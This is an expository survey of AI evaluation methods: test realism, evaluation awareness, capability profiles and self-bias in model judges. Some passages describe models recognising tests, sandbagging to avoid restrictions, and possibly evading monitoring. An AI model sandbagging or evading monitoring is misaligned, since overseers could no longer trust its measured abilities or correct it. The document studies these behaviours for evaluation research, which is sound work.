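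A target model may recognise a test without saying so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as the real one, so it would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. The rate was 4.6% for standard Petri tests of coding agents and rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

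Ahlqvist and colleagues used a copy of the target as the judge. They also had such a copy criticise the auditor's drafts and choose the most realistic version at each turn. Win rates improved but stayed well below 50%:

| Target | Standard Petri | With criticism and redrafting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

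In a separate experiment on coding tasks, the target ran inside the software that real users use, such as Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 9% to 21%, but the rates of the other four targets stayed at 3% or less.

Low rates don't prove that a judge has detected something artificial, because the tests often involve harmful or high-stakes requests and most real conversations don't. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the harmful ones least realistic. The rate can also be too high. In a LessWrong post, Menon reports that judges favour whichever transcript comes second, and that pairwise comparison makes tests look more realistic than the same judges' separate ratings do, by 28 to 45 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge in Kissane's experiments, so the 32.8% may be an overestimate.

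Models can often recognize fixed tests too. In a 2025 study that *EvalDetectBench* builds on, Needham and colleagues found that nine models could tell tests from real use with an AUROC of up to 0.83. The 12 models in *EvalDetectBench* scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts. On a selection of benchmarks, three leading models answered "test" for more than 83% of the questions on average. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of six models (AUROC above 0.7).

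These results show that models can recognise tests when someone asks them or examines their internals, but not how often they do so unprompted. How often models openly say they suspect a test gives a lower limit. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of Petri tests.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour either. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks as the tests became more realistic. In the other experiment, three target models misbehaved more in the redrafted scenarios, while GPT-5.5 misbehaved less. But those scenarios were also longer, more gradual and less blunt, so suspicion may have had little to do with the changes. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, refused cruder versions of harmful requests but complied when they were part of routine work.

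### Deliberate underperformance

A target may also be able to answer correctly but do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might do this if it predicted that a high score would lead to restrictions. Evaluators can't distinguish sandbagging from inability by the score alone.

An evaluator model can look for inconsistencies, such as a target that misses easy date questions but gets harder ones right, or one that works out 5 March but answers 6 March. A score far below chance is also suspicious. A target guessing at random on 40 questions with four choices each would get about ten right on average, and its chance of getting none right would be about one in 100,000. A target that gets none right probably has some information about the correct answers, unless the letters in the answer key don't match the choices.

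Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models that had secret instructions to behave oddly, including one told to underperform on research. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from unmodified models, including the one that underperformed. This was a fairly easy case because Bloom had a description of exactly what to look for. Its summary also reported that the unmodified model underperformed in 14% of scenarios by doing slightly worse work, which would look much the same as ordinary variation in quality.

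Tests of whether a model recognizes a test also have this weakness. They assume that the model answers honestly when asked whether a transcript comes from a test, and *EvalDetectBench* acknowledges that neither it nor earlier work has checked this. METR raises a related worry about future models. GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, so METR inferred that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If later models show much less misconduct, they may have improved or may have learned to evade monitoring, and METR thinks outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

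### What successes and failures show

A correct answer shows that the target can do the task under those conditions, as long as it didn't guess, take a shortcut or remember the answer. Finding the two prime factors of 2,021,027 is strong evidence because luck is unlikely to produce them, while picking the right one of four choices is weak evidence. Neither shows that the target will succeed regularly. The target in the opening example could calculate the date, but it got 9 of 20 wrong when it couldn't write out its working.

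A single failure shows only that the target model failed under the conditions of that test. The model's 18 refusals at the law firm are good evidence of how it handles legal questions, but not of whether it can do arithmetic.

Repeated failure under varied conditions is much better evidence of a missing ability than a single failure. If a target had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail 60 independent attempts in a row less than 5% of the time. But 60 rewordings that all forbid the target to write out its working test only one condition. The evaluator has to vary the things that might matter, such as working, examples, tools and setting, and report what it tried, for example "no success in 60 attempts, half of them with a calendar program". One sound success under other conditions would overturn the conclusion that the target lacks the ability. A target that is holding back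 could fail under every condition, so even a long run of failures is weaker evidence when the target might have a reason to hide what it can do.

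## Turning scored questions into a capability profile

A capability profile is a set of claims about how a model will answer questions it hasn't yet been asked, and the scored questions are the evidence for those claims. For example, the evaluator model wrote that the target "appears to treat every century year as a leap year" based on nine questions. That claim also predicts how the target will treat 1700 and 2300, which none of the questions covered.

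That evidence can be weaker than it looks. The same profile lists counting days correctly in ordinary years as one of the target's abilities, because the target got all 19 such questions right. A target with a true success rate of only 85% would get all 19 right about one time in 20.

### Four forms of profile

Suppose the next question asks for the date 45 days after 20 January 2300. The correct answer is 6 March, because 2300 has no leap day. Four kinds of profile would give a reader different expectations:

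| Form | Invented entry | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Table of scores | Dates: 73% | Right, with a probability of 73% |
| Tree of skills | Dates → day counts → century years without a leap day: 1 of 9 | Probably wrong |
| Ability levels | Quantitative reasoning: level 3.5 | Probably right, because the sum is easy |
| Written description | Treats every century year as a leap year | Wrong, with the answer 5 March |

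The 73% is the earlier score of 22 out of 30, and it is little help with a single question. A table of scores is better suited to comparing many models on the same list of abilities, as *HELM Capabilities* does (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025).

A tree divides each subject into narrower skills, so a reader can trace a low score to one branch. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such trees to profile models' weaknesses. But each split leaves fewer questions per branch, and the tree has a branch for century years only if a person or model identified that as a separate skill.

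Ability levels put the target and the question on the same scale. They can be detailed. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates 35 separate abilities for mathematics alone. Levels help predict when a question will be too hard for the target, but they tend to miss a narrow fault in an easy skill.

Only the written description predicts which wrong answer a model will give. But it is the hardest form to compare between models, and a fluent description can easily overstate the results.

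### Keeping the descriptions that compress the data

The search for failures called task elicitation ends with a pile of questions that the target got wrong, each with the evaluator's hypothesis about why. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, a version of the paper discussed earlier, explain how they reduce this pile to a short written profile:

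1. A language model reads the hypotheses and questions and proposes features that describe them, such as "contains cross-references".
2. A clustering program groups near-duplicate features and removes the repeats.
3. Llama 3.1 8B measures how predictable the whole collection of text becomes when it is given each feature. The program keeps the feature that helps most.
4. The program looks for the feature that helps most in addition to those it has kept, and repeats this step.

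The measure of predictability is perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose between 12 equally likely ones. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

In an invented example, the failed date questions have a perplexity of 12. The description "crosses the end of February in a century year" lowers it to 8, "mentions 29 February" lowers it to 9, and "takes place in a law firm" lowers it to 10.5. The program keeps the first. Adding the second would lower perplexity only to 7.8, because it covers mostly the same questions, while adding the third would lower it to 7. So the program adds the law firm description next, although it lowered perplexity the least on its own.

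One entry in GPT-4o's profile describes a question that "may exploit the model's potential confusion between historical and current legal statuses". The search found that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, has trouble with false claims repeated in the prompt and with legal questions full of hypothetical scenarios. Brown and colleagues order the entries by *AutoBencher*'s measure of novelty, so a task that only weak models fail ranks low.

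The published profiles mark which of five models each description applies to, but the marks don't show how often a model fails. A missing mark may mean only that the search on that model didn't explore that area.

Low perplexity shows that a description fits the text of the questions, but not that it explains the failures. The legal profile includes "uses passive voice for neutrality" and "features nested lists for clarity", which would fit many merger agreements. To test whether nested lists cause errors, an evaluator would need control questions with the same content but no lists.

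The small, noisy question sets that Brown and colleagues warn about become a bigger problem when several descriptions share one set. If the roughly 50 questions from a run were divided equally among ten descriptions, each would rest on five questions. The program also writes the descriptions after the search has ended, so they are best treated as hypotheses to test with another round of questions.

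### A report on each group of tasks

*Automated Capability Discovery*, the open-ended search in which GPT-4o set tasks for itself, produces a longer document. An embedding model and a program called t-SNE first place the task descriptions on a flat map, and another program groups tasks that lie close together. Lu and colleagues give the evaluator the groups, the target's responses and the grades, and ask it to write a "Capability Report" in three steps:

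1. Choose surprising successes and failures from each group.
2. Explain what the tasks in the group have in common, and what the examples show about the target's strengths and weaknesses.
3. Merge these explanations into an overall summary of key abilities, typical mistakes and broad trends.

Any errors in the grades carry over into the report. The contradictory pyramid question that GPT-4o "passed" could appear there as evidence of good spatial reasoning. Because people still have to help choose the examples, Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to "augment, not replace" existing tests.

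The same groups can be used to break down another model's scores. When Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B all 1,330 tasks that GPT-4o had set itself, it did worse than GPT-4o in nearly every group. The gap was wide on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning and narrower on imaginative writing, where a judge has fewer grounds for marking down a weak answer.

Because GPT-4o had adjusted those tasks to its own level, some were probably too hard to reveal much about Llama. In a new run with Llama as the target, GPT-4o wrote 1,395 tasks suited to Llama's level. On one of them, a logic puzzle, Llama repeated the same deductions about a Norwegian and a Swede until it reached its length limit.

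### Two evaluators, one target

A profile also depends on which model does the asking. Lu and colleagues ran the search on GPT-4o twice, with a different evaluator each time and 5,000 proposals in each run:

| Evaluator | New tasks | Groups | Tasks per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,873 | 46 | 62 |

The number of groups doesn't measure how many abilities GPT-4o has, because a clustering program will usually find more groups with more than twice as many tasks on the map, and t-SNE can make groups look more separate than they are. The subjects of the tasks are more informative. Claude covered most of the same subjects as GPT-4o and added many abstract and interdisciplinary tasks, on topics such as quantum-inspired biology and language design across cultures.

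In one of Claude's tasks, GPT-4o had to invent a language for an underwater species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues count its answer as a success, though they acknowledge that such tasks are extremely difficult to score. In another, it had to assign each letter of the alphabet to one of ten colour words and encode a message. It plainly failed to follow the instructions, because it used animal names instead. But with only ten words for 26 letters, some letters had to share a word, so nobody could have reliably decoded even a perfect answer.

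Claude and GPT-4o both evaluated GPT-4o, but someone who read only Claude's results would probably think of it as a creative model, while someone who read only GPT-4o's would see more about puzzles and programming. Repeating the examination with the same evaluator wouldn't reveal this difference, because GPT-4o covered roughly the same areas in each of its shorter runs. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest combining several evaluators. This would show which findings depend on one evaluator's choice of topics, though not which mixture of tasks best represents the target's real work.

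### Estimating skills that nobody tested

Lu's search leaves gaps in areas the evaluator doesn't happen to test. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) first maps the whole subject, then estimates the target's scores in untested areas. The paper tries this in mathematics, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the evaluator.

The evaluator first lists broad areas, such as algebra and calculus, and then specific skills within each area, such as linear equations. It writes and solves problems for each skill, and a separate call to the same model checks the solutions. This produced 8,529 tasks covering 78 skills in ten areas, about 109 per skill.

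Even with 109 tasks, a target's score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so a target that scores five points higher on one skill than on another may not really be better at it. Afkanpour and colleagues also found that many tasks within a skill were alike, so a score may describe a narrower skill than its label suggests.

They checked 180 tasks by hand. The evaluator had solved 172 of them correctly. Its checking step accepted 158 of those solutions and one of the eight wrong ones, so only one of the 159 accepted answers was wrong, but the step also discarded 14 good tasks.

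Testing every skill becomes expensive when a subject has thousands of them. To estimate the untested ones, an embedding model converts the name, area and description of each skill into 512 numbers, and t-SNE reduces these to a position on a flat map. A statistical method called Gaussian process regression then assumes that skills close together on the map have similar scores. In the simplest case, with one measured skill and no measurement error, the estimate for another skill is

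estimate = *m* + *k*(*s* − *m*)

standard deviation = σ√(1 − *k*²)

*k* = exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²)

Here *m* is the expected score before any testing, σ is the uncertainty in that estimate, *s* is the measured score and *d* is the distance between the two skills. The setting ℓ controls how far a result's influence spreads.

Suppose *m* is 70%, σ is 20 points and the target scores 40% on the measured skill. For a skill at distance ℓ, *k* is about 0.61, so the estimate falls from 70% to 52% and the uncertainty falls from 20 points to 16. At three times that distance, *k* is about 0.01 and the result barely changes either number.

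The method can next test either the skill with the most uncertain estimate or the skill whose result should most reduce total uncertainty. The first rule may pick an isolated skill at the edge of the map, while the second favours skills with many untested neighbours.

For the experiment, Afkanpour and colleagues used o3-mini's scores on all 78 skills. They held back half the skills for testing and let the method choose from the other half, starting with two picked at random. The error on the held-back skills fell at a similar rate under both rules, but the second rule reduced uncertainty faster.

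This is encouraging but weak evidence. Afkanpour and colleagues plot the error but give no figure for it in the text, and o3-mini did consistently well in every area, so guessing its average score might have come close for most skills. The fall in uncertainty is even weaker evidence, because the formula for the standard deviation includes the distance between skills but not the measured score. With the settings fixed, uncertainty would shrink just as fast if neighbouring skills were unrelated.

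The assumption that similar skills have similar scores fails in the date example. "Counting days across leap years" and "counting days across century years" would be very close together on the map, but the target was reliable on the first and nearly always wrong on the second. If only the first had been tested, the method would have incorrectly predicted a high score on the second, with high confidence.

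### Ability levels on common scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what each question demands and then find the level of demand at which the target model starts to fail. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

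The ratings use 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. Microsoft's *ADeLe* explains that basic arithmetic would rate low on the quantitative reasoning scale and an Olympiad-level proof much higher.

The last two scales cover features that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. The other is volume, or how much work the question involves. A target that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though the tenth is no harder than the first. Zhou and colleagues separately record how likely a guess is to fail, which is 75% for a question with four choices.

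GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements, and GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Because the ratings come from reading the question, they also work for newly written questions, whose difficulty item response theory can't estimate until test-takers have answered them.

To measure one ability, such as knowledge of natural science, the program proceeds as follows:

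1. At each level, it keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher. A level 3 science question that needs level 5 logic is left out, because the logic might cause the failure.
2. It calculates the target's success rate at each level.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to these rates. The target's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%.

Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. With a plausible slope, the curve would give it about an 83% chance of answering a level 3 question correctly, 59% at level 4 and 30% at level 5, so it would still miss some questions below level 4.3.

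An ability level, unlike an average score, should stay the same when the mix of questions changes. Llama got 62% of the selected science questions right. If the test contained 500 copies of every level 5 question, Llama's score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would not change. Adding new questions to the top category could lower the measured ability, however, because that category has no upper limit and the new questions could be much harder than the old ones.

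Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models. Larger models knew more. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and working out what other people think. The result for working out what other people think is tentative because only about 300 questions tested it.

The scales have no upper limit in principle, but the difficulty of the questions is limited. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, got 84% of all the questions right. The best models still did fairly well at level 5, so ability scores above 5 come from extending the curve beyond the data. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which profiles 21 models, notes that some of its scores are extrapolated in this way. Harder questions would be needed to measure models from 2026 meaningfully.

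### Predicting results on new questions

A profile is a claim about how the target would do on questions it hasn't been asked, so we can test it by asking some of them and checking whether the profile predicted the results better than the target's average score did. The average can predict how many questions the target will get right on a similar test, but not which ones, because it assigns the same chance to every question.

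For each of their 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that used a question's ratings to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They measured the predictors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a predictor gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. AUROC averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks missing from the training data and 0.75 on benchmarks missing from it. Using a model's average score as the prediction for every question would give 0.5 in each case.

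The estimates were also well calibrated, meaning that a model got about 70% of the questions right when the predictor gave it a 70% chance of answering each one correctly. They were off by an average of about one point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict success from a question's text. It did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The ratings seem to capture something that carries over between tests, while the text-based predictor probably relied partly on surface features of particular benchmarks.

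GPT-4o had rated the questions, and its results were the easiest to predict. This does not necessarily reflect bias in the ratings, because the text-based predictor was also most accurate for GPT-4o.

These figures support the ratings more directly than the profiles, because the predictor learned from the ratings and from thousands of the target's answers. It never used the 18 ability levels that a reader would see. A reader with only the profile can still make rough predictions, but the published accuracy doesn't apply to them. For example, if a model is at level 2 on an ability and a question demands level 4, the model will probably fail, and its shortfall in that ability is a likely reason.

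People or another model can use a written profile to predict which questions the target will get right. In the date example, they should predict that it will miss questions about 1700 and 2300 and get those about 2400 right. Six questions would be enough for a first check, as long as the evaluator writes down the predictions before the target answers.

### Recognising and choosing a model

*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) was an early project on written profiles. According to Brown and colleagues, it judged the profiles by how informative people found them, how faithfully they described the model, and how well the model could be identified from them.

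One way to test identification is to show a reader two profiles and a set of answers, and ask which profile belongs to the model that wrote the answers. A reader who is right about half the time has learned nothing from the profiles. But a high score doesn't prove that a profile describes ability, because a remark such as "uses many bullet points" may be enough to identify a model. Accurate profiles can also produce a low score, since two models with the same strengths should have similar profiles.

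A profile that helps someone choose a model has to reflect the work they need done. Suppose model A gets 99% of ordinary dates right but fails on century years, and model B gets 95% of both right. The developer with the invoices should choose A, because her invoices won't cross February 1900 or 2100, but an archivist should choose B. A profile that only listed "century years" as A's weakness could lead the developer to choose B.

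Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of choosing a team of four models in *You're Hired*, along with simpler baselines such as choosing at random. Some methods compared the models' written descriptions, and others compared their results. In one method, a "recruiter" model interviewed and scored every candidate over several turns, and the four with the highest scores formed the team.

Cao and colleagues conclude that methods based on measured capabilities are the safest default, and report gains of up to 36.1% over simple methods. The advantage was far from uniform. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by some of the teams from a pool of ten small models, when team members took turns to criticise and revise an answer:

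| Selection | School maths | Truthfulness | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no team | 65.6 | 59.3 | 47.0 |
| Four at random | 45.4 | 42.8 | 42.7 |
| Four best individual scores | 60.2 | 50.2 | 36.1 |
| Most similar abilities | 72.2 | 47.6 | 25.5 |
| Most different abilities | 60.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| Most different benchmark scores | 12.2 | 30.0 | 42.5 |

The two methods that compared abilities used item response theory and always began with the two strongest models. The method in the last row looked only for differences in benchmark scores. Cao and colleagues point out that weak models can seem distinctive because they make unusual errors, which probably explains the 12.2% in mathematics. An accurate profile can therefore still lead to a bad choice if the person or program using it applies the wrong criterion.

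Cao and colleagues recommend interviews mainly for keeping malicious models out of a team. For general use, they prefer the methods based on measured capabilities. An interview may well reveal a lot about the candidates, but the ranking keeps only one number for each, which can't show that the top four all have the same weakness.

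## How the choice of evaluator model biases the result

The target in the date example treated every century year as a leap year. If that model had been the evaluator and had written the answer key from memory, it would have recorded 5 March as the answer to the question about 20 January 1900. It would then have earned the point by giving the same answer when tested, while a better model that gave the correct answer, 6 March, would have been marked wrong.

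Self-bias can arise when a model writes questions or when it grades answers. A model may do better on its own questions because it picks subjects it is strong in, words the questions in ways it handles well, or repeats the mistakes in its own answer key. As a judge, it may score answers from itself or its family higher than equally good ones from other models. Even unrelated models will mark each other's wrong answers as correct if they make the same mistake. Hiding the author's name from a judge can't fix this, though it might remove the judge's bias toward its own answers.

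### A translation test with three examiners

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied self-bias in translation. Working at Google and ETH Zurich, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written a text graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the grades for each text into a ranking, with 1 as the best place, and averaged the results:

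| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model came first on its own test. (The figures in each column add up to much less than 6, so ties must have been common and must have shared the better place.) The measure of self-bias is

self-bias = own ranking − mean ranking by peers

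For Claude, this is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. Gemini's figure is −0.261 and GPT-4.1's is −0.294. A negative figure means that a model's own test ranks it higher than its peers' tests do. Anyone who relied on Claude's test alone would have chosen Claude, which the other two tests ranked last.

The formula compares each model's ranking of itself with its peers' rankings of it, but the peers favour themselves too. Suppose three models are equally good. A and B each put themselves first and the other two joint second, while C puts all three joint first. C's self-bias is 1 − 2 = −1, while A's is only 1 − (2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, so C looks the most biased even though it is the only fair judge. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative self-preference and not the distance from a true ranking. Their table is good evidence that the choice of evaluator can change the winner, but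 much weaker evidence that Claude is about twice as biased as the other two.

They then separated writing from grading. To isolate writing, they had MetricX-QE, a separate scoring program from Google, grade the translations. To isolate grading, they had the models judge translations of 200 human-written texts per language from FLORES-200, a public translation benchmark. The self-bias in each case was:

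| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Self-bias fell for all three models when the writer no longer did the grading, and most of Claude's disappeared. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing and the bias from grading compound. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more self-bias when they only graded than when they did both jobs. The researchers caution against comparing those two results because the texts differ, but on these figures grading could account for nearly all of the two models' self-bias.

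### Why a model does well on its own texts

Xu and colleagues suggest that models have an advantage on their own texts because each model's texts are repetitive in their own way. Despite instructions to vary subject, length and style, each model's Bemba and Aymara texts shared more character sequences with its own texts on other subjects than with another model's texts.

About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's degenerated into repetition, with at least ten repeated four-word sequences. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini wrote one word dozens of times in a row, but when it translated the passage, it left out the repetition and finished the sentence normally. The other models were somewhat more likely to keep such repetition in their English translations. None of Claude's texts degenerated this way, yet Claude had the largest self-bias when it did both jobs, so repetition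 can't be the main cause of its bias.

Models also seem to avoid texts they can't translate. In the main experiment, the models had to supply an English translation with each text. When the researchers dropped this requirement, MetricX's error score for Gemini's Bemba texts rose from 2.73 to 8.49, which suggests Gemini had been writing easier texts. Self-bias remained without the requirement, though, so this isn't the whole explanation either.

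To test whether variety helps, the researchers took the 50 texts from each set of 200 that were least similar to the model's other texts. With MetricX as the grader, self-bias was smaller for these texts than for 50 random ones. It went from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.053 to +0.045 for Claude. Filtering for variety is easy, but it did little to correct self-bias when the models also did the grading, reducing it by 0.09 for Gemini, 0.02 for Claude, and not at all for GPT-4.1.

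Most of this evidence comes from languages the models write poorly. When they instead wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias ranged from −0.15 to +0.14, with no consistent direction.

The researchers also tried open-ended chat questions in the style of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The models wrote the questions and graded the answers, without human votes. Gemini's self-bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba, and Claude's was +0.01 and −0.18. Xu and colleagues conclude that self-bias nearly disappears in languages that the models write well. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit this pattern, and with only three models, one exception is enough to make the conclusion doubtful. Its self-bias was about −0.21 in English and Korean and −0.22 in Bemba.

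### Repeating a mistake in the answer key

Translation has no single correct answer. For tests that do have one, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared generated tests with human-made benchmarks. They divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then subtract the same ratio for the human-made benchmark:

self-bias = (own score / average score) on its own test − (own score / average score) on the human-made benchmark

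Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%, and 50% on a human-made benchmark, where the average is also 50%. Dividing each score by the average for that test, to allow for their different difficulty, gives 1.10 and 1.00. The model's self-bias is the difference, 0.10, and a positive figure means that the model favours itself.

Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average score of 60%, that equals about 6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding.

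A human-made benchmark is a more independent standard than a vote among peers, but contamination can distort it. If a model has trained on the benchmark's questions, its score there is too high and its self-bias looks too small. Models that haven't trained on the questions then look worse on the benchmark than they are, which makes their self-bias look too large. A statistical check found signs of contamination for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding.

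Yuan and colleagues also estimated how much each possible cause contributes:

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | The model's questions, reworded and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

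The parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, and o3-mini is only a stand-in for human experts, who were too expensive to use. But the answer key matters so much more than the other two parts that the order of importance is probably right.

A model can benefit from writing the answer key even if it makes a given mistake only some of the time. Suppose A answers the question about 1900 with 5 March 80% of the time and 6 March 20% of the time, and B does the reverse. If A writes the key and then takes the test, its two answers agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while B's answer agrees with A's key only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If B writes the key, B has the same advantage. Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that models on average score at least as high against their own keys as against keys written by the whole group.

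### Whether judges favour their own answers

A judge model may often choose its own answers because they are better. To control for this, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order. They counted how often the judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

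Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three showed no clear preference. Better judges weren't reliably less biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for other models' answers, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, compared with 42.2% for other models', a bias of −0.229.

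These results depend on the two outside models' judgments. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude's answer was actually weaker in some of the "equal" pairs, and Claude was right to reject it. On a set of deliberately close cases, human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for much of what earlier studies called self-preference. A judge model that answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell good answers to that question from bad ones, and so may sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by accident. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and looked at how the vote changed.

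When Llama 3.3 70B answered an MMLU question wrongly, it voted for its own answer about 65% of the time and for another model's wrong answer about 42% of the time, which is evidence of real self-preference. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the two rates were almost the same. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the preference judges also showed for other models' wrong answers. The results were similar but less precise when the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge.

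Being told who wrote an answer can be enough to bias a judge model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text, so that style could not reveal which model had answered. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Judges scored a selection higher when a label attributed it to them and lower when the label attributed it to another model, whether or not the label was true.

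The grading instructions in the translation experiment didn't name the translator, but all three models still rated their own translations more favourably. They may have recognised their style. They may also have repeated their mistakes when grading, since a model that has the wrong meaning for a Bemba word will mistranslate it and then accept the mistranslation as correct. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A judge from another company would help in either case, unless it has the same word wrong.

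### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models had answered 14,042 four-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

The difference matters when a judge grades from its own knowledge. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right and a target gets 65 right:

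| | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 60 | 20 |
| Judge wrong | 5 | 15 |

The judge passes the target's answers to the 60 questions both models get right and fails its answers to the five that only the target gets right. If the two models agree on a third of the 15 questions they both get wrong, the judge also passes five wrong answers, and the target scores 65, which is its true score. If they agree on 60% of those questions, the judge passes nine wrong answers and the target scores 69. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

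Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of how alike two models are, after allowing for their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example with nine shared wrong answers, the models agree on 69% of the questions. Two independent models with the same accuracies would agree on 0.80 × 0.65 + (0.20 × 0.35)/3, or about 54%. The similarity is therefore (0.69 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.32. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every choice.

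One study compared nine judges with 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered each question twice, once with choices and once in their own words. The judges marked the free answers without an answer key, and the study used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51%.

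All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. Among equally accurate models, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Goel and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to the judge without also changing its ability.

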